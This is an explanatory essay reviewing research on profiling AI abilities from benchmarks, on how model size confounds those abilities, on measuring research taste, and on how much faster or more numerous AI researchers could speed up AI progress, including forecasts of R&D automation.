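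They soon had to drop two abilities: attention and inhibitory control (which includes resisting distractions) and prospective memory (remembering to do something later). The two raters' scores for these abilities were almost unrelated, with correlations of at most 0.09, so there was no consistent measure of difficulty. For the 16 abilities they kept, the correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.81.

The remaining abilities were hard to tell apart, because questions that required a lot of one tended to require a lot of others. Prunty and colleagues therefore merged the 16 into eight groups, so working memory no longer had its own score. They stress that the abilities may still be distinct, and that the benchmarks don't test them separately.

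The next problem was how to combine strengths and weaknesses. Suppose a system is 2 units above what a question demands in language but 1 unit below what it demands in planning. If strengths fully offset weaknesses, the average margin is 0.5, and the logistic curve gives a 62% chance of success. If only the ability with the lowest margin counts, the chance is 27%. Prunty and colleagues chose a rule in between, which gives 41% in this example.

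They chose this rule by simulating 20 artificial systems with known abilities and checking which rule recovered those abilities best. Under the chosen rule, the true and estimated patterns of strengths had a correlation of 0.92. But the simulated systems followed the same rule as the method used to measure them, so the test shows that the calculation works if the rule is right, not whether real systems follow it.

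To find out what jobs require, the researchers surveyed 410 employees in fields from warehousing to programming. Each employee picked the five most important activities in their work. For each activity, they designed an imaginary robot helper by dividing 100 points among the five abilities they thought it would need most. The researchers calculated a system's suitability for the activity as the average of its abilities, weighted by these points.

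Of six systems from Google and OpenAI, Gemini 3.1 Pro came first on all 18 activities and Gemini 3 Flash came second. The order of the other four changed little from one activity to another. All six had similarly shaped profiles, with knowledge and language near the top and reasoning about objects near the bottom. The employees also gave most activities similar weights. The profile therefore added little to a single overall score for choosing among these systems. There were a few exceptions, such as GPT-4o mini, which did relatively well at building rapport.

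None of the systems did the work in this study. The researchers acknowledge that their scores compare systems and don't give the probability that one will succeed. The employees judged which abilities were important, not how much of each the work demands. They also described how people do the work, and a machine may do it another way. Programmers rely heavily on planning, for example, while an AI system may get further by recognising familiar patterns in code. A convincing test would compare the suitability scores with the results of deployments.

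### Are the fitted abilities more than model size?

Larger models tend to do better at almost everything, so an "ability" found in benchmark scores may reflect little more than model size. Suppose two small models score 30 and 40 on a logic test and 40 and 30 on a language test, while two large models score 70 and 80 on logic and 80 and 70 on language. Across all four models, the two tests correlate at 0.88. But among models of the same size, the one that is better at logic is worse at language.

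Kearns (2025), in the Oxford master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that model size distorts both of the usual ways of finding abilities in benchmark scores. Social scientists use factor analysis, which was designed for people and does not account for a model's number of parameters, so the main factor they find largely reflects size. Computer scientists combine many scores into a few numbers and use these to predict other scores, but they ignore measurement error. Their numbers also tend to reflect size, and they fit the quirks of the particular benchmarks too closely.

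Kearns proposes a model in which size affects abilities, and abilities affect scores, with some random error in each score. This allows a system to be better or worse at something than its size suggests. On results from a public leaderboard of language models, the model removed the dominant factor that seemed to represent size. It also fitted the data better than factor analysis and predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than the computer scientists' approach.

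Like the comparison between the Llama and distilled models, this suggests that the abilities contain information beyond model size. But Kearns corrected only for parameter count, so differences in data and training methods could still produce a common factor.

This problem affects Zhou and colleagues' profiles less, because they fit each model's profile separately, so it doesn't depend on which other models are in the sample. The profiles in the workplace study are harder to interpret because they differed mainly in overall level. Outsiders can't check how much of that difference is due to model size, since Google and OpenAI don't publish the sizes of most of their models.

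### Choosing which experiment to run

Research is a good test of what a list of resources leaves out, because two people with the same laboratory can use it very differently. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this difference by giving AI models and human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data or modelling human preferences. Participants designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate AI system wrote and ran the code for all of them. Each participant had one H100 chip for up to 40 hours of computation, within an overall limit of 120 hours.

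A model's score, or multiplier, is the computing time an expert needs to reach a certain result divided by the time the model needs. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. The 24 experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two of them attempted each problem, and models were compared with the best human attempt.

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. OpenAI's o1 scored 0.07 and GPT-4 about 0.03. The best model was about 85 times as efficient as GPT-4 with the same chip, time limit and programmer, so a description of the laboratory's equipment would not have distinguished the two cases.

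The models differed in size and training, and each could think for as long as it liked within the overall time limit. To see how much thinking helps, Jaffe and Sherburn ran Claude Opus 5.0 at several levels of effort. Its multiplier rose with the number of tokens it used. In the most intensive version, the model had to keep thinking between experiments, and it often wrote down numerical predictions and reasons to abandon an experiment. This version was an estimated 1.38 times as efficient as the model's usual maximum setting and cost 53% more money. The confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may have had no effect. Extra serial steps probably do improve research judgement somewhat, but over this range they improved it much less than the progress between GPT-4 and Opus 5.5 did.

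In the best human attempts, the experts also first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. The models mostly didn't do this, and Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. A larger memory or a faster chip wouldn't correct this difference in method.

How fast the models are improving depends on the measure. Since December 2025, the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months, while the quality of their final results, with the same 40 hours of computation, has doubled only every 14.6 months. These rates can differ because progress on a problem usually slows towards the end. A model that finishes 10% ahead of the expert may have passed the expert's final result after 15 of the 40 hours, which gives a multiplier of 2.7.

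The problems were also unusually convenient, because participants could check their progress with a quick, reliable score and didn't have to decide which problem was worth working on. When the researchers withheld the score on four problems, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The lower figure understates the model's performance, because the human results used for comparison still came from the version with the score. With only four problems, the drop could also be due to chance. None of the 540 solutions the researchers classified contained a fundamentally new component. The same was true of the experts' solutions, most of which combined known methods.

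*rTaste* (2026) comes closer to testing that first decision by having models propose small experiments inspired by a recent paper. Most of the proposals were sound, but few opened a new research direction. The models differed more in the kind of experiment they proposed than in how often their experiments were sound. Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 stayed closer to the original paper, and their predictions were correct more often. Two smaller models more often proposed experiments that did not settle the question.

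Price also made a large difference. When a capable system ran its experiments, a small model roughly matched the most cost-effective large one in how many sound, worthwhile experiments each dollar bought, but it produced fewer that went beyond the original paper. A laboratory that wants to check published claims cheaply might therefore rank the models differently from one that wants new ideas.

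## How much power do faster minds or more copies add?

Forecasters commonly assume that 100 times as many researchers would do about 10 times as much useful work, while researchers who think 100 times as fast would do up to 100 times as much. In AI research, progress would speed up by less than the increase in work in both cases, because researchers also need computers to run experiments. These forecasters measure power as the rate of progress, not in bits, and their forecasts depend on a few exponents that nobody has measured well.

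### The value of doing things in sequence

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argues that the twenty-first century differs from the eleventh mainly because there has been time for events to happen one after another, a resource he calls serial causal depth. No number of inventors could have developed jet planes at the same time as the first internal combustion engines. Intel could have hired twice as many researchers, though at great expense, since it already spent about 17% of its sales on research and development. Yudkowsky infers that Intel expected its most valuable discoveries to depend on earlier ones, so that twice the staff would not have produced new chips twice as fast.

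Computers can perform an enormous number of steps in sequence, a property called serial depth. A conversation with one remark every five seconds for 150,000 years would contain about 10^12 remarks. A processor from 2013 could run about 10^14 steps in a day. But a processor step is far simpler than a remark, and Yudkowsky expected AI progress to depend more on better algorithms than on faster chips.

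Yudkowsky thinks that science gains much more from an extra decade than from extra scientists. He judges that the world changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, although there were vastly more scientists in the later period. One explanation is that discoveries build on each other, in which case copies of an AI system would face the same limit. He finds it more plausible that the cause is mostly problems with human institutions, such as scientific bureaucracy. Copies of an AI system might avoid those problems, so an estimate based on human science could understate how much extra copies would add.

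### Kasparov against the World

In 1999, Garry Kasparov played a game of chess over the internet against a team that anyone could join. More than 50,000 people took part, with about 5,000 voting on a typical move, and four young chess stars coordinated the team. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. Yudkowsky points out that the voters together had thousands of times as many synapses as Kasparov but could share their thoughts only through language, so a player who had analysed a position couldn't copy their understanding of it into 100 other heads.

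The game is weak evidence about speed, because Kasparov wasn't thinking faster or for longer than his opponents. It pitted one excellent player against a large group of mostly weaker ones. The team played far better than its best individual members could have, so the extra people did help. Yudkowsky added in a footnote that the evidence was substantially weaker because Kasparov had apparently been reading the team's discussions during the game.

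One objection to the argument for serial depth is that it neglects working memory. Someone who can hold four ideas in mind still holds only four after a hundredfold speed-up. If a proof requires comparing ten ideas, they have to write some down and keep going back to them, which uses up part of the extra speed. Adding people doesn't solve the problem, since 5,000 voters who can each hold four ideas don't combine into one mind that can hold 20,000.

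Yudkowsky also argues that an immortal person who couldn't understand linear algebra could simulate the mathematician John von Neumann by hand on an endless paper tape without ever understanding the subject. With enough time and paper, the person would produce the right answers, so memory and understanding matter most when time is limited.

### The parallelisation exponent

The usual formula for comparing speed with numbers is:

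effective labour = *s* × *N*^λ

Here *s* is how fast each researcher works and *N* is the number of researchers, both relative to the current team, and λ is the parallelisation exponent. At λ = 1, doubling the staff doubles the effective labour, and at λ = 0 it adds nothing. The table shows how much effective labour a larger team provides if everyone works at the current speed.

| Number of researchers | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.7 |
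|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 2.5 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| 100 times as many | 6.3 | 10 | 25 |
| 10,000 times as many | 40 | 100 | 631 |

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a value of about 0.5 for programmers. One participant in a discussion of such forecasts said 0.4 was about the harshest penalty they had heard of, and thought it came from studies of software. Using 0.7 instead of 0.4 doubles the estimate for a team ten times the size, and multiplies it by 16 for a team 10,000 times the size.

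It is hard to estimate λ from historical data, because research also gets harder as the easy ideas run out. Economists often assume that technology improves at a rate proportional to *N*^λ / *A*^β, where *N* is the number of researchers, *A* is the current level of technology and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the number of researchers in a field doubles every year and the quality of its technology doubles every six months, that pattern can continue only if λ is twice β. A λ of 1 with a β of 0.5 fits the data exactly as well as a λ of 0.5 with a β of 0.25. But if the field suddenly got 100 times as many researchers, progress would be 100 times as fast under the first pair of values and 10 times as fast under the second.

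λ may not be constant either. In the earlier example of the sequence lock, 1,023 checkers were only as good as one who was ten times as fast, which corresponds to a λ of 0.33. With about a million checkers, the advantage only doubles, to 20 times, and λ falls to 0.22. An exponent estimated from small teams would therefore overstate what a huge team could do.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) makes the same objection to the standard models, in which enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds. Trammell argues that a field can use only so much research effort at any time, and that better tools for dividing and combining work raise this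 limit.

### What doesn't speed up with thought

Yudkowsky notes that doubling the speed of every astronomer might not speed up astronomy, because they would still have to wait for telescopes. But most laboratories close overnight so that the researchers can sleep, which he takes as a sign that human thinking limits them more than equipment does. That seems right at today's speeds, but the equipment in a laboratory that is open for eight hours a day could do at most three times as much work, so researchers who thought 100 times as fast would soon be waiting for it.

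In AI research, the main equipment is computers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a simple formula for how labour and computation combine:

rate of algorithmic progress = labour^0.55 × experiment computation^0.45

Labour here means effective labour, or how many times as fast the whole staff seems to work. If effective labour quadruples and computation stays the same, algorithms improve about 2.15 times as fast. Redwood Research attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one-third to larger training runs. The training runs don't speed up, so overall progress is about 1.75 times as fast. The next table combines this with a λ of 0.5.

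| Change, with the same computers | Effective labour | Algorithmic progress | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times as many researchers | 4 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Researchers 16 times as fast | 16 | 4.6 | 3.4 |

Redwood Research considers exponents for labour between 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would put the last figure between 1.9 and 5.0. It trusts the formula only for increases of less than about thirtyfold.

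The effect of larger increases is harder to predict because it depends on how well labour can replace computation. Forecasters describe this with the same family of averages that Fourati used to combine ability scores. The table below gives labour and computation equal weight and keeps computation fixed.

| Type of average | Labour × 2 | Labour × 100 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | 1.41 | 10 | No limit |
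| *p* = −0.155, the AI Futures Project's median estimate | 1.40 | 6.7 | 87 |
| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 1.33 | 2.0 | 2 |

A company that had only seen its labour double could hardly tell these formulas apart. But under one of them, unlimited labour would at most double the rate of progress, while under another it could increase the rate without limit.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines what would happen if AI systems took over all AI research while the stock of computers stayed fixed. Better algorithms would let the same computers run more AI researchers, who would find still better algorithms. In the economists' formula above, progress then accelerates if λ is larger than β. Forethought estimates that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months. It also estimates that AI software has probably improved faster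 than the research effort behind it has grown, which would mean that λ is larger than β.

Forethought identifies two main obstacles: fixed computing power limits the number of experiments, and training a new model can take months. It replies that with better algorithms, experiments and training runs also need less computing power. This is plausible for experiments that work on small models. Better algorithms help less if researchers can learn what they need only from models near the size of the best ones, because they may use every gain in efficiency to train a more capable model instead of finishing training sooner.

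Trammell agrees that Forethought's kind of evidence is informative, but adds a condition. If tools for working in parallel improve at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the explosion happens as predicted. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve even more slowly, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. Nobody knows which case applies, and Trammell says researchers have barely studied the question.

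People can also be a bottleneck while they remain part of the process. Liang (2026) models a task as many small decisions, some of which are too novel for an AI agent to make. If the share of novel decisions stays the same, a project ten times as large takes roughly ten times as much human effort, however fast the agent is. Better agents reduce this effort, but it still grows in proportion to the project's size. This is a theoretical result, and the share of novel decisions could fall quickly as AI systems improve.

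### Slow corporations

AI Futures Project's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025) approaches the problem from the other direction, by asking how badly a company would do if its staff were slower. It compares three imaginary AI companies with the same total amount of computation:

| Company | Time | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | One week | 800, less skilled |
| NormalCorp | One year | 4,000 |
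| AutomatedCorp | 50 years | 200,000, all world-class |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI researchers who each work 50 times as fast as people. Most people feel that SlowCorp would achieve very little. The essay argues that if NormalCorp makes progress at least ten times as fast as SlowCorp, AutomatedCorp should be at least about ten times as fast as NormalCorp, with a best guess of about 20 times.

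One reader replied that the comparison isn't symmetrical. SlowCorp suffers partly because it has too little labour, and partly because today's research methods suit today's balance between labour and computation. AutomatedCorp would have more labour, but those methods would suit it poorly too. With so much labour, it could probably develop better ones, so this objection seems to lower the estimate without refuting it. Another reader thought people mainly disagreed about how research is structured. If each discovery depends on the one before, extra workers achieve little, but if there are many routes to the same goal, they can work around a slow step.

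Redwood Research's formula gives a similar answer. With a λ of 0.4, 50 times as many workers count as about five times the labour. Combined with the fiftyfold speed, that makes about 240 times the labour, which would make algorithmic progress about 20 times as fast (240^0.55). The higher speed alone would make it 8.6 times as fast, and the extra workers alone only 2.4 times. The agreement is not strong confirmation, because a 240-fold increase is well outside the formula's intended range and the calculation leaves out AutomatedCorp's better staff.

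### Teams of AI agents

Copies of an AI system can share knowledge far more easily than human colleagues can, but Trammell points out that they also tend to share blind spots. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (December 2025), Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team in 180 configurations, holding the computing budget fixed. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, teams with a central coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. On web browsing, the best kind of team did only about 9% better. On planning tasks where each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. Teams also tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks.

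These results fit the distinction between dependent and independent steps well, but they don't provide a value for λ, which describes what happens when total labour grows. Here the budget was fixed, so each member of a larger team could do less. Anthropic's multi-agent research system beat a single agent by about 90% on the company's own research tests, but it had a bigger budget, since such systems typically used about four times as many tokens as single agents.

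Trammell proposes a more direct experiment. Researchers could give increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measure each group's progress over a fixed period. They could then see at what point extra agents mostly repeat each other's work, and how much that point shifts with better coordination tools.

### Estimating the speed-up from AI

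Since late 2025, forecasters have also been able to look for AI's effects inside the companies that build it. The simplest measures are misleading. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

Redwood Research therefore recommends asking how much faster the whole staff would have to work without AI to be as productive as they are with it, rather than how many more people the company would need. When Anthropic gave a figure of 4 for its Mythos Preview model, Redwood Research estimated the speed-up at only about 1.55, which would make overall AI progress less than 20% faster.

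The most detailed evidence is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times if other companies' models are included.

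If AI alone has doubled the rate of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much by working backwards from the doubling. Growth in training computation hasn't sped up, so algorithms must be improving about two to three times as fast. If labour and experiment computation matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that, or four to nine times. Several months of faster progress have also used up some of the easier ideas, which raises her rough estimate to about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally reported about a 12-fold speed-up.

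Cotra stresses that this is like giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes outside, not like giving them nine colleagues. By the formula above, matching this speedup by hiring would take 100 times as many staff if λ is 0.5, and more than 300 times as many if λ is 0.4. She doubts that any amount of hiring would have been enough.

Her calculation assumes that the company didn't also give its researchers more computation for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it had a strong reason to do so, because faster researchers can make use of more experiments. With Redwood Research's exponents, tripling the speed of algorithmic progress takes about 7.4 times as much labour if computation stays the same, but only three times as much if computation also triples. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is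 less than half. METR's finding that faster growth in *training* computation doesn't explain the acceleration doesn't rebut this argument, which is about computation for experiments.

Outsiders can't easily resolve the disagreement. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted evidence includes the analysis of bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

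The AI Futures Project relied heavily on METR's report in its November forecast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without help from AI. They expect AI systems to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress.

Their main model combines programming labour, computation for experiments, and "research taste", which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Programming labour has a λ of about 0.5. Computation also has diminishing returns, so doubling it counts as about 1.6 times as much. The model sets taste at 1 for a typical researcher and about 3.7 for the best in a thousand. Working memory and bandwidth have no terms of their own, so they can affect the forecast only through how well the AI systems program or do research.

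The model had not predicted the acceleration. In August, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that progress would be at least 1.7 times as fast by November. For the new forecast, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures that matched the estimate from METR's report, and half of these reached the milestone by February 2027. Simpler methods, such as extending recent trends in research taste or in employees' reports of their own productivity, gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. These methods depend largely on data from one company, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. In each case, the forecasters started from how much AI systems had already achieved, rather than calculating it from the systems' speed, memory or number of copies.
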